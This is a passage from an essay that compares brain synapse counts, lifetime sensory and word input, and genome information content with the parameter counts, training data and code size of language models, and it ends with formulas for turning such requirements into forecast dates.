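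This does not prove that the brain learns badly. A 70-year life lasts about 2.2 billion seconds, so a person has some 45,000 synapses for every second of experience. Llama 3.1 405B had 39 tokens of text for every parameter. The brain has far less experience per connection, so it faces a different learning problem. Kaplan's scaling study found that larger networks learn more from the same amount of text, so the brain may use its extra synapses to learn quickly from little data rather than to store more information. If so, the number of synapses reflects how evolution balanced hardware against experience, and an engineer who can supply more data can choose a different balance.

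The brain also does work that a language model never does, such as controlling about 600 muscles and making sense of sight, sound and touch. Turing relied on a version of this argument when he supposed that thinking uses only a small fraction of the brain. However, this extra work can't account for the whole gap. For GPT-4 to match the part of the brain that handles language and reasoning, that part would have to contain no more than 0.6% of the synapses. This seems far too low, because large areas of the human cortex deal with neither the senses nor movement.

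A parameter stays fixed while a model is in use, but a signal at a synapse can change the receiving neuron's responses for milliseconds, minutes or days, and sometimes permanently. Schwartz's four extra bytes were for storing the short-term changes. He also thought that one stage of processing by neurons might equal ten or more stages of simple electronic switches. Matching everything one synapse does could therefore take several parameters. The number depends on how much of the synapse's chemistry intelligence needs. Some models reason well without that chemistry, which suggests that much of it is unnecessary for reasoning.

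### An upper bound or a coincidence

Forecasters use the word "anchor" for a known biological quantity that stands in for an unknown machine requirement. There is a good argument for treating the synapse count as an anchor, but only as an upper bound. The human brain shows that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses are enough for general intelligence. If engineers can build parts that do as much as synapses, and train them as effectively as the brain trains its synapses, they will need no more than that. The estimate has exceeded the size of the first successful machine for all three abilities scored here, unless the first model to finish day-long tasks was far larger than anyone suspects.

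The argument depends on both conditions, and nobody in 1988 could be sure of either. If the brain's learning method had been much better than any people could devise, a machine might have needed a thousand times as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Researchers did find a method that works, but not by studying synapses, so the synapse count turned out to be an upper bound partly through luck.

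Treating the figures as more than a bound requires explaining why model sizes should be related to the brain at all. Developers chose those sizes to suit their budgets and the scaling rules of the time, which made GPT-3 more than three times the best size for its training budget. Models have also grown since 2020, reducing the gap to 10¹⁴ from 2.8 to about 1.3 orders of magnitude, so how good the match looks depends on the year.

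A close match can also be a coincidence. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. These numbers agree to within a tenth of an order of magnitude, far closer than any synapse estimate came, but nobody believes that a parameter is equivalent to a whole neuron. The synapse estimates in the table span 5.5 orders of magnitude, so a model of almost any plausible size would have been close to one of them.

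The coincidence explains why Sagan's figure seems so accurate when compared with GPT-5.5. It doesn't undermine the bound, which depends only on the existence of a working brain and a rough count of its connections. But the bound is two or three orders of magnitude above the first successes, and nearly five above a small model that does school mathematics, so it is a poor guide to how much information a machine needs. It remains untested for the physical skills of a house cat, because no machine has them yet.

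## Adding up a lifetime's input

Counting synapses measures how much a brain can store, which may be far more than it ever stores. Other researchers added up the information a person takes in over a lifetime. Some counted nerve impulses and others counted words or images, and their totals range from a few billion bits to more than 10²⁰. The equivalent for a language model is its training text.

### Every nerve impulse for sixty years

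The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, made the largest estimate in *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958, the year after he died. He supposed that a nerve cell receiving signals from the senses takes in about 14 distinct impressions a second, and counted each as one bit. He then treated all of the brain's nerve cells, which he put at 10 billion, as receivers of this kind:

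10¹⁰ cells × 14 bits a second × 2 × 10⁹ seconds (60 years) = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits

He took this as the amount of memory a person needs, because he assumed that nobody truly forgets anything. He thought an impression stayed in the brain even after it left the centre of attention. The computers of his day stored at most about a million bits.

Merkle thought the figure was almost certainly too high. The larger error is treating every nerve cell as a receiver. Most nerve cells get their signals from other nerve cells, so von Neumann counted the same information again each time one cell passed it to the next. The two optic nerves, which carry everything the eyes send to the brain, have only about 2 million fibres between them. At von Neumann's rate of 14 bits a second for each fibre, they would deliver 5.6 × 10¹⁶ bits in sixty years, about 1/5,000 of his total. The assumption about forgetting matters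 less, since a person who lost 99% of the total would still have 2.8 × 10¹⁸ bits.

Even that estimate counts every impulse as new information, although someone looking at a wall gets nearly the same signals from one second to the next. Zheng and Meister measured a rate of ten bits a second in human behaviour. Over sixty years, that would add up to 2 × 10¹⁰ bits, ten orders of magnitude below von Neumann's total.

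### The words a child hears

Words are easier to count than impulses. For *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children* (1995), Hart and Risley recorded 42 Kansas City families for an hour a month until the children were three. Children of professionals heard about 2,150 words an hour, working-class children 1,250, and children in families on welfare 620. Assuming 100 waking hours a week, Hart and Risley estimated that by age four, children of professionals would have heard about 45 million words and children in families on welfare about 13 million.

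The difference became famous as the "30-million-word gap", and critics have attacked it since. Only six of the families were on welfare, and a visitor with a tape recorder may change how parents talk. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) had children wear small recorders all day and found a gap of about 4 million words by age four. Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2019) found wide variation within each social class, and much higher counts when they included talk by other relatives and talk the child overheard. Hart and Risley's defenders answered that children learn less from overheard speech. The dispute matters greatly for education policy but much less here, because the competing totals differ by at most about a factor of ten.

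Deb Roy of the MIT Media Lab collected the most complete record of one child. For his Human Speechome Project, he fitted his house with 11 cameras and 14 microphones and recorded most of his son's waking life from birth to age three. His team transcribed about 8 million words from the period when the boy was 9 to 24 months old, including some spoken by the boy himself. At that rate, a child would hear about 83 million words by age 13.

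Totals for adolescents therefore come to about 100 million words. Frank (2023) gives a wider range. A child who hears little language might get 100,000 words a month, reaching 6 million by age five and 30 million by 20, while a keen reader might have taken in 400 million by 20.

A hundred million words take up 4 billion bits at five letters a word and eight bits a letter. At Shannon's rate of about one bit a letter, they contain only half a billion bits of information, half of what Landauer thought an adult remembers. Storing every word heard in childhood would take less space than a small language model that runs on a phone.

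Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Even GPT-3 was trained on over 2,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

### Hinton's argument from seconds of life

Geoffrey Hinton used the length of a human life to work out what kind of learning the brain must do. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) dates the argument to November 2014, when he answered readers' questions on Reddit. In the answer reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), he says that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that people live for only about 10⁹ seconds, which works out to 100,000 synapses per second of life.

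Hinton assumed that experience has to set all these synapses, so each second must supply something like 100,000 constraints. Teaching can't supply that many, since a parent who names an object every ten seconds, choosing among a thousand familiar ones, gives the child about one bit a second. Only the senses provide enough, so Hinton concluded that the brain must do a lot of unsupervised learning, which means finding structure in its input without being given the right answers.

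This was a good description of what would work for language, since pretraining needs no labels. Hinton didn't say the input would be text, though, and his starting point, a learner with far more parameters than data, doesn't carry over to language models, which are trained on more tokens than they have parameters.

Hinton had made a similar argument about vision, with a specific number, in the abstract of *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*. He wrote that human object recognition uses about a trillion synapses and that a competitive computer system would probably have to learn a similar number of parameters, so it would need to learn from unlabelled pictures. But AlexNet, which he built with two of his students and which beat every rival in 2012, had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. His estimate was 4.2 orders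 of magnitude too high, and the winning system used supervised learning, which he had expected to fall short.

Hinton later said in an interview on VoiceTube that he had long blamed supervised learning for neural networks' disappointing results in the 1990s, but that the real problem was "just a question of scale". By 2020, he was calling for both larger networks and more data, according to Slashdot's *AI godfather Geoff Hinton*.

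### Reading the curve instead of the child

Some researchers had already reached that view by measuring how programs improved as they got more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested programs that chose between words people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle" or "then" and "than". Any well-edited text contains the right choice, so nobody had to label the training examples by hand.

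At the time, most researchers trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained four different learning methods on up to a billion. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and it was still rising for every method at a billion words. The ranking of the methods also changed as the text grew, so results on a million words were a poor guide to which method was best. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its spending between developing algorithms and collecting text.

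Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), made the general case in an essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They observed that speech recognition and translation had advanced further than other language tasks, though these two were not easier, because people already produce transcripts and translations in their ordinary work. They advised researchers to use unlabelled text, which is far more plentiful, and argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. For many tasks, they thought, about a billion examples cover nearly everything a program will encounter.

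Neither work estimated what general intelligence requires, so we can judge only the direction of their claims, which was right. Performance kept improving over at least four more orders of magnitude of text. Kaplan's 2020 scaling study in effect repeated Banko and Brill's experiment, with models predicting all text instead of a few confusable words.

Halevy and his colleagues were wrong about the model. They had in mind something close to a giant table of short phrases. Google had released one in 2006, with counts of sequences of up to five words from a trillion words of web text, over four times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. But a table of five-word phrases can't connect a pronoun with a name on the previous page, and most long sentences are new, so no table contains them. Google had the text 14 years before GPT-3, but it lacked a network that could learn more from it than phrase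 counts, and the computing power to train one.

Banko and Brill's programs were still improving at a billion words, although 100 million are enough for every teenager. This was a warning that machines would need more words than an estimate based on children would suggest.

### Training on a child's share of text

Since 2023, a yearly competition called BabyLM has tested how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child gets. Entrants may use 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The models do well on basic grammar but poorly on almost everything else.

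The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model earns a point if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. Ten times as much text added only five points, so models seem to learn most of this grammar early.

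Rarer constructions are much harder for small models. To turn "The boy who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, not the first. Small models barely beat chance at forming such questions, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children reach adult-like grammar by five, after hearing about 50 million words. That total is near the top of the range for a five-year-old, and by Frank's lower figure some children have heard only 6 million by that age.

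The kind of text matters less than one might expect. Networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as networks trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children. They don't conclude that grammar must be inborn, because the failure of current models doesn't show that all models would fail.

Progress has also been uneven. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no 2025 entry trained on 100 million words beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. The organisers had also hoped to test models by giving them instructions and examples in a prompt, but dropped the plan because models trained on so little text can't reliably use them. Earlier research had found that the necessary mechanism forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of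 training, about 20 to 40 times what a child hears by 13.

In 2026 a model built by an AI system took the lead in the 10-million-word version. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system at Zhejiang University, read the literature, designed the experiments and built the model. On 8 September the model's overall score was 42.25, while the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The score is an average of nine very different measures, not a percentage.

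The separate measures are easier to interpret. The ten entries that Yang and colleagues compare scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, below GPT-BERT's 81%, probably in part because the rules now limit a model to ten passes through its text. They scored 17% to 29% on tracking objects as someone moves them between boxes, and 36% to 41% on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5%.

So 100 million words are not enough for a language model built by any known method. Frank points out that even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, while models trained on 100 million words produce incoherent "autocomplete". The child must be getting something the word count doesn't include.

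### LeCun's four-year-old

For Yann LeCun, the missing input is mainly vision. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copies out an earlier version of his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres, and LeCun allowed ten bytes a second for each:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

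He estimated that the largest models were trained on 10¹³ tokens of text, or about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data. In his view, text is too scarce and carries too little information for a machine to learn from it how the world works.

By 2026 LeCun had scaled back his claim. The Next Web reports him saying that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision. The new total implies about one byte a second for each fibre. That rate fits *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006), which recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second. It is also close to von Neumann's 14 bits. LeCun's total is far smaller than von Neumann's because he counted only the fibres that come from the eyes, and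 only four years.

Here are the lifetime counts beside the 374 trillion bits of text that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which passed as human in conversation:

| Estimate | What it counts | Bits | Orders of magnitude above Llama's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1958 | Every nerve cell for 60 years | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5.9 |
| LeCun, earlier version | Optic nerves for 4 years | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 |
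| LeCun, 2026 | Optic nerves for 4 years | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 |
| Words heard by age 13 | 100 million words | 4 × 10⁹ | −5.0 |

LeCun's later figure is almost exactly right by this measure, but the match means little because both sides of the comparison could have been different. A two-year-old would have seen half as much and a 40-year-old ten times as much, and Meta chose 15.6 trillion tokens based on its budget and how much good text it could find. LeCun also uses the comparison to argue that text will not be enough, not to estimate what a conversational model needs.

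The argument has not held up well for common sense, since GPT-4 got full marks for commonsense questions after training mostly on text. It is stronger for physical skills, such as moving through a cluttered kitchen, because people seldom describe them in enough detail for anyone to learn them by reading.

### How much of the seeing counts

The usual reply to LeCun is that most of what a child sees is repetition. Ordinary high-definition video takes about 1.5 billion bits a second before compression, but streaming services send it at around 5 million, about 300 times less, with little visible loss. If the optic nerve's signals could be compressed as much, the four years of vision LeCun counts would come to about 3 × 10¹² bits, less than a tenth of the 39 trillion bits of information in Llama's text.

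They probably wouldn't shrink that much, because the retina has already compressed some of the data. A participant in the forum debate *Data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on* notes that most visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve. The participant distinguishes this from data that reaches the brain but changes almost nothing there, such as another look at one's own bedroom wall. LeCun's count leaves out the data the retina discards but includes the repetitive data that reaches the brain.

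LeCun accepts that video is redundant and says the redundancy makes it useful, because a network that learns by prediction can learn only from input that is partly predictable. He is right, but the redundancy also weakens the comparison in bytes. A child who has already learned about falling can predict what the thousandth falling spoon will do, so seeing it adds bytes to the total but very little knowledge.

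The other standard objection is that blind children miss all of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes, yet learn to talk and reason. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman describe a girl, blind almost from birth, who used even the words "look" and "see" sensibly. When asked to look at something, she explored it with her hands. Hearing would deliver about 3.5 × 10¹² bytes in four years, a thirtieth as much as sight, if each of the roughly 60,000 fibres in the two auditory nerves carried one byte a second. LeCun could answer that blind children also learn through touch and movement, which this estimate leaves out. That would support the claim that children need experience of the physical world, but not that they need 10¹⁴ bytes of it.

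### Models that see what babies see

Researchers can now test part of this directly, because families have recorded hundreds of hours of video with cameras on their children's heads. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours from 34 children. The network is given one frame, plus a few patches covering a tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the patches mainly help the network work out what moved.

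The researchers find objects without teaching the network what an object is. They shift a small patch of the picture and see what else the network moves with it, and the parts that move together are an object. With similar methods, the network could correctly judge which of two points was further away over 90% of the time, and it was nearly perfect on most simple physical events, such as a hand pushing one thing into another.

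A version trained on 132 hours of one child's life, less than 1% of the time a four-year-old has been awake, did about as well on most tasks. LeCun is right that a machine can learn basic physics by watching, without labels, but it seems to need far less watching than his total suggests. However, the tests are limited to very short events and leave out object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists.

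The experiment also bears on LeCun's preferred method. According to The Next Web, he holds that networks fail at predicting video pixel by pixel because too much of it is unpredictable. He thinks they should predict an abstract summary of the scene instead. V-JEPA2, a model of that kind, did well on the physics test when trained on a large collection of videos, but not when Aw and colleagues trained it on the children's recordings. Their own network, which predicts pixels, did well with either training set. It is shown a tenth of the second frame, which removes much of the unpredictability that LeCun worries about.

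Learning words from the same recordings is much harder. An earlier network trained on 61 hours of recordings from one boy, Sam, matched many words to pictures, as Scientific American reported, but in at least one test the pictures came from its own training video. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) set harder tests of nouns, adjectives and grammar. Two common types of network trained on 863 hours of children's video scored near chance on these tests. The same types did well when trained on a similar number of captioned photographs.

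The difference lies in how well the words fit the pictures. Lin and colleagues measured this by comparing real pairs of speech and images with shuffled pairs, on a scale where 0 means the real pairs fit no better than the shuffled ones. Captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and the children's recordings 0.01. A parent who says "Put your shoes on, we're late" is usually not describing the shoes. The networks therefore learned very different amounts from two datasets of about the same size, a difference that counting bytes would not have predicted.

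Children do learn words from such input, so they have something these networks lack. It may be inborn, either as knowledge or as a way of learning. Aw and colleagues draw this distinction, and their own network started with only a way of learning. The difference may also be social, since a baby can follow a parent's gaze and choose what to look at, while a network gets whatever the camera recorded.

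Or children may learn more from each experience by going back over it. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, reports that a network given two years of childlike experience began to learn words only once it could revisit its past. BabyLM's organisers once justified letting models reread their text without limit by saying that people keep learning from their memories of language. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers offered no evidence for this. If it is true, a child effectively learns from many more than 100 million words, because some count several times.

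## Reading the requirement off the genome

If something inborn lets children learn language from so few words, nearly all of it must have come through their genes. The length of the human genome is known, so another way to estimate the requirement is to count the information a mind starts with. A language model's counterpart to the genome is the program that defines and trains it.

### From letters to lines of code

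DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T, so each letter takes two bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters:

3.1 billion letters × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes

A person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are almost identical, so most authors count one. If the genome contains the whole inborn design of a human being, the inborn design of the mind can't take up more than 775 megabytes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized this argument. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he argues that the brain is complex but not vastly so, because the genome describing it holds so little information.

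In a 2010 conference talk, Kurzweil took the arithmetic further. Myers's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* quotes a press report of the talk. Kurzweil started with the genome's 800 million bytes, removed the redundancy to get 50 million, and assigned half of that to the brain. At 25 bytes a line, those 25 million bytes come to a million lines of code.

Kurzweil's compression step is wrong as he described it. He called it lossless, meaning a program could rebuild the exact sequence from the smaller file. But Dynomight reports in *How Much Information is in DNA?* that the best programs shorten a genome by only about 25% unless they can consult a reference copy of human DNA. That leaves about 580 megabytes. The genome does contain many repeats. In *Information content of human intelligence and life*, the mathematician Warren Smith (2006) mentions a short sequence called Alu whose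 million-odd copies make up about 11% of our DNA. But the copies have mutated separately, and a lossless file has to record every difference.

Kurzweil's 50 megabytes makes more sense as an estimate of how much DNA does anything useful. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA*, a discussion on LessWrong, puts the useful share at 80.4% if it includes all DNA with detectable biochemical activity, and at 8.2% if it includes only DNA that natural selection has kept from changing. The 8.2% comes to 64 megabytes, close to Kurzweil's figure. Dynomight guesses that the shortest DNA that would still produce the same person takes up 60 to 750 megabytes, but the calculation counts the two bits per letter twice. Correcting this gives 30 to 375 megabytes.

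Other species also show that raw genome length means little. By Smith's figures, a lungfish has about 30 times as much DNA as a human, and the whisk fern, a simple plant, has nearly 80 times as much. A pufferfish has less than a quarter as much DNA as a zebrafish but almost as many genes.

### Counting what genes do

Eric Baum wanted to explain why people cope so well with situations they have never met. A short program that fits a lot of data will probably fit new data too, while a long one may only have memorised the data. Baum (2004), in *What is Thought?*, proposed that a mind is the execution of an evolved program that exploits the compact structure of the world. According to Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, Baum estimated the length of the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

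Baum also made a lower estimate, which Smith reworked. A typical protein is a chain of 300 amino acids of 20 kinds, so spelling one out takes 300 × log₂ 20, or about 1,300 bits. But many different chains can do the same job. In one experiment, about one in 10¹¹ random short proteins could bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Picking out one in 10¹¹ takes only about 36.5 bits. Smith doubled the total to allow for the DNA that regulates genes:

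23,341 genes × 36.5 bits × 2 = 1.7 million bits

(Baum's own total was over four times higher because of an arithmetic mistake.) The estimate extrapolates from one experiment on one simple function to every protein in the body. But even if useful proteins were as rare as one in 10²², the total would only double.

Smith then estimated the information at each stage between genes and memory:

| Stage | Bits |
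|---|---|
| All human DNA | 5.8 × 10⁹ |
| DNA that codes for proteins or regulates genes | 10⁸ |
| The chemical network of a cell | 3 × 10⁶ to 4 × 10⁷ |
| Synapses in the brain, at one bit each | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| A lifetime of visual input | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| What a person can remember | 10¹⁰ to 10¹³ |

He argued that each count overstates the true information, so the smallest comes closest. The smallest count is of the information in the chemical network, in which proteins and other molecules affect each other and so direct the growth of the body. In his simpler version, it takes 2.4 million bits to describe which of 33,000 chemicals affect which others, how strongly, and how much of each the fertilised egg contains. A version that also counts the pieces of RNA that cells cut and rejoin takes 32 million bits.

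Humans and chimpanzees share about 98% of their DNA, so Smith divided both totals by 50. He concluded that a "blueprint" for human intelligence needs only 6 or 81 kilobytes. But this covers only the changes that turn an ape's design into a human's, so building a mind from it would also require the ape's design.

The speed of evolution gives a rough check on that difference. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned one calculated limit. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them breed, one in eight is selected, which amounts to three bits of information. With more realistic family sizes, the limit is about one bit per generation. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about five million years ago, or 250,000 generations of 20 years. At one bit per generation, selection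 could have added 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes, which lies between Smith's two figures. Yudkowsky noted that another argument allows evolution to work faster.

### A seed or a blueprint

Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, called Kurzweil's premise "utterly false". In his view, the genome contains a set of molecular tools and some rules for when to use them, and the brain's design emerges only as billions of cells interact during growth. One of his examples is RHEB, a small protein that Kurzweil's compression would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps control how cells grow, but biologists could learn this only by changing one protein and watching what happened to others.

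Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome. He was using the genome only to set an upper limit on how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers rejected this too, arguing that the number of transistors in a processor doesn't limit the information in the games and operating systems that run on it. The neurologist Steven Novella added in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to speech.

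The critics are right that the genome doesn't limit how much an adult knows, since most of that knowledge came in through the senses. Kurzweil accepted this and said that even a perfect simulation of a brain would do nothing until somebody trained it.

The objection is weaker against a limit on the inborn design. In the forum exchange *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one participant compares DNA to the seed from which a computer game generates a world. Another replies that this process can't create useful design information from nothing. A short seed in Minecraft produces endless landscape, but someone who wants a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to describe would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find it. Growth can likewise fill a brain with detail, but it can't by itself supply the useful part of the design.

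The egg and the environment could also supply it. Smith estimates that the starting amounts of all the chemicals in the egg take only 160,000 bits to describe. The environment supplies far more, but the brain may need little of it to wire itself up. The kittens raised among vertical stripes needed only two bits of information to adjust to their surroundings. Anything more specific that a child learns, such as French or the layout of a kitchen, counts as part of a lifetime's input.

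The genome argument therefore limits the information a mind inherits to 775 megabytes, and probably to less than a tenth of that, but it doesn't limit how much the mind learns afterward.

### Short programs can be hard to find

The size of a design also doesn't show how much work it takes to find. Baum estimated that evolution tried roughly 10³⁵ creatures on the way to humans. After that many trials, a search through every possible program in order of length would have covered programs of up to about 116 bits. Smith puts the number of living things in Earth's history as high as 3.6 × 10⁴⁴, which would extend the search only to 148 bits. The program in human DNA is 80 million bits long by Baum's higher estimate.

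Evolution must therefore have searched far more efficiently than that. Baum considered a hypothetical method that finds the best program of n bits after n⁴ trials. For 80 million bits, it would need about 4 × 10³¹ trials, well within the number evolution could have made. Natural selection needs fewer trials because it keeps small changes that help and builds on them. Evolution also reuses large units. One gene in effect means "build an eye here", so a single mutation can move or repeat a whole organ.

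Palermo doubts that the comparison is exact, because evolution has no fixed set of data to reproduce and no single best organism to find. But the comparison explains why Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code was such a poor guide to the date. A software company can write a million lines in a few years if it knows what they should do. Some forecasters have since used the amount of computation evolution used in its search as an anchor.

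### Architecture against content

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson began debating on a shared blog whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and they held a live round in 2011. The answer depended largely on whether intelligence is mostly architecture (a general design for thinking and learning) or mostly content (a mass of particular knowledge and skills).

Yudkowsky thought general intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and he cited the genome as evidence. He argued that at least 90% of its 750 megabytes is junk and that the rest has to describe the whole body, so the brain must be simpler than Windows Vista. Chimpanzees also have almost the same brain areas as humans, and he thought the five million years since the two lineages split were too short for evolution to build much complex new machinery. He concluded that a small change in design must have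 made an enormous difference, and guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights as important as Judea Pearl's work on causality.

Hanson answered that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate culture. He compared a mind to New York, whose value comes from thousands of details that people got right over time. A new city in a desert would attract few residents even if its street plan were better. He found Lenat's case for Cyc plausible and expected that, if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's facts. Yudkowsky called Cyc's contents "fake knowledge", because replacing its English words with random symbols would leave almost nothing to connect the symbols to the world.

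*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review on LessWrong, checks their predictions. It finds Yudkowsky clearly right about Cyc, which no leading AI system has needed. But he also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person. Hanson thought most progress in AI came from running old methods on cheaper hardware, which describes the following decade much better. One commenter defends Yudkowsky by pointing out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it.

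On content, the review finds evidence for both. AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person without seeing any human games, and in 2017 Yudkowsky cited this as support for his view. But the most general systems are language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Six hundred lines of code

The sizes of the two parts can now be compared. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a public program written for teaching and experiments, uses about 300 lines to define a language model and about 300 more to train it. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. At 45 characters a line, the code takes up about 216,000 bits, while the trained parameters take up 2 billion, over 9,000 times as many.

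Larger models need little extra code to define them. Meta's published definition of the Llama 3 network is also only about 300 lines, even though the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 30 million times as many bits as all of nanoGPT's code. But Meta needed much more code to clean the text, coordinate thousands of chips and carry out the later training, so 600 lines is a minimum for the basic method, not the total for a good chatbot.

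nanoGPT also relies on other software. It needs the Python language and a library called PyTorch, which together take up about 350 megabytes, nearly half as much as the genome. But most of that is there for convenience. Another of Karpathy's programs, llm.c, trains GPT-2 without either of them in about 1,000 lines of C.

| Estimate of the starting design | Bits | Orders of magnitude above nanoGPT |
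|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 4.5 |
| Kurzweil, the brain's half | 2 × 10⁸ | 3.0 |
| Baum, program in DNA | 8 × 10⁷ | 2.6 |
| Smith, chemical network | 2.4 × 10⁶ to 3.2 × 10⁷ | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Baum, by protein function (corrected) | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 0.9 |

All of these estimates are too high by this measure, as expected of upper limits, and all but Kurzweil's cover the whole body as well as the brain. They would be closer to the size of an AI company's complete software, but nobody outside the company can count that.

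Yudkowsky was right that the architecture would be tiny, and Hanson that the content would be vast. Yudkowsky also came closer on how architecture and content would combine, because in 2011 he described a machine that would absorb existing knowledge from the internet by itself. But he expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computation than a person, and language models need far more text than any person reads. Researchers took decades to arrive at those 600 lines, so their brevity doesn't show that a small team could have found them quickly.

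### Squeezing a network through a genome

Language models, like Turing's child machine, have to learn almost everything. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals, by contrast, aren't especially good at learning, and that their brains come "mostly prepackaged" by the genome.

In 2019 Zador pointed out that the genome can't specify the brain's wiring by listing connections. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list for 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds. The genome must instead contain compact rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it may help, because short rules can capture only patterns that are useful in general.

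He and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks. They gave every neuron a label and trained a much smaller network to compute the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels. The small network serves as a genome from which a program can rebuild the large one. In results published in 2024, they compressed several image-recognition networks by orders of magnitude this way. The rebuilt networks could perform almost as well as the fully trained ones before any training of their own. On harder problems, they also adapted more easily to new tasks.

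These networks recognised images, which depends on regular patterns. A language model also stores millions of arbitrary facts, which no short rule can generate. Even so, MNN-Pocket, the small model that can do school mathematics, would fit into the human genome four times over, though not into the 64 megabytes that natural selection has preserved. Those 64 megabytes also specify a liver and an immune system, yet a child born with them can learn a language from far fewer words than any network needs.

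## Turning a requirement into a date

Most of the people who estimated what a mind requires also wanted to know when machines would have it. They calculated a date from the requirement, the amount available at the time and the yearly growth in that amount:

years to wait = log(requirement ÷ amount available now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Growth here means the yearly multiple, so a supply that doubles every year has a growth of 2. If a machine needs a million times more computation than anyone can afford, and the affordable amount doubles every year, the wait is log₁₀(1,000,000) ÷ log₁₀(2), or 6 ÷ 0.30, which is about 20 years.

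Because of the logarithms, a mistake about the requirement moves the date surprisingly little when growth is fast:

| Error in the requirement | Doubling every 18 months | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 5.0 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| Thousandfold | 14.9 years | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Millionfold | 29.9 years | 10.8 years | 5.8 years |

Doubling every 18 months is a common form of Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper chips. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the other two rates, which are the growth in effective compute that Cotra assumed in 2020 and the growth measured later.

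A mistake about growth stretches or shrinks the whole wait, so it matters more when the goal is further away. Over the twelve orders of magnitude in Cotra's case, it shifted the date by ten years, nearly twice the effect of a thousandfold error in the requirement at the slower rate. With only three orders of magnitude to cover, the requirement matters more, because the same mistake about growth shifts the date by two and a half years, while a thousandfold error in the requirement could mean that the machine is already possible.

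### Moravec's hardware date

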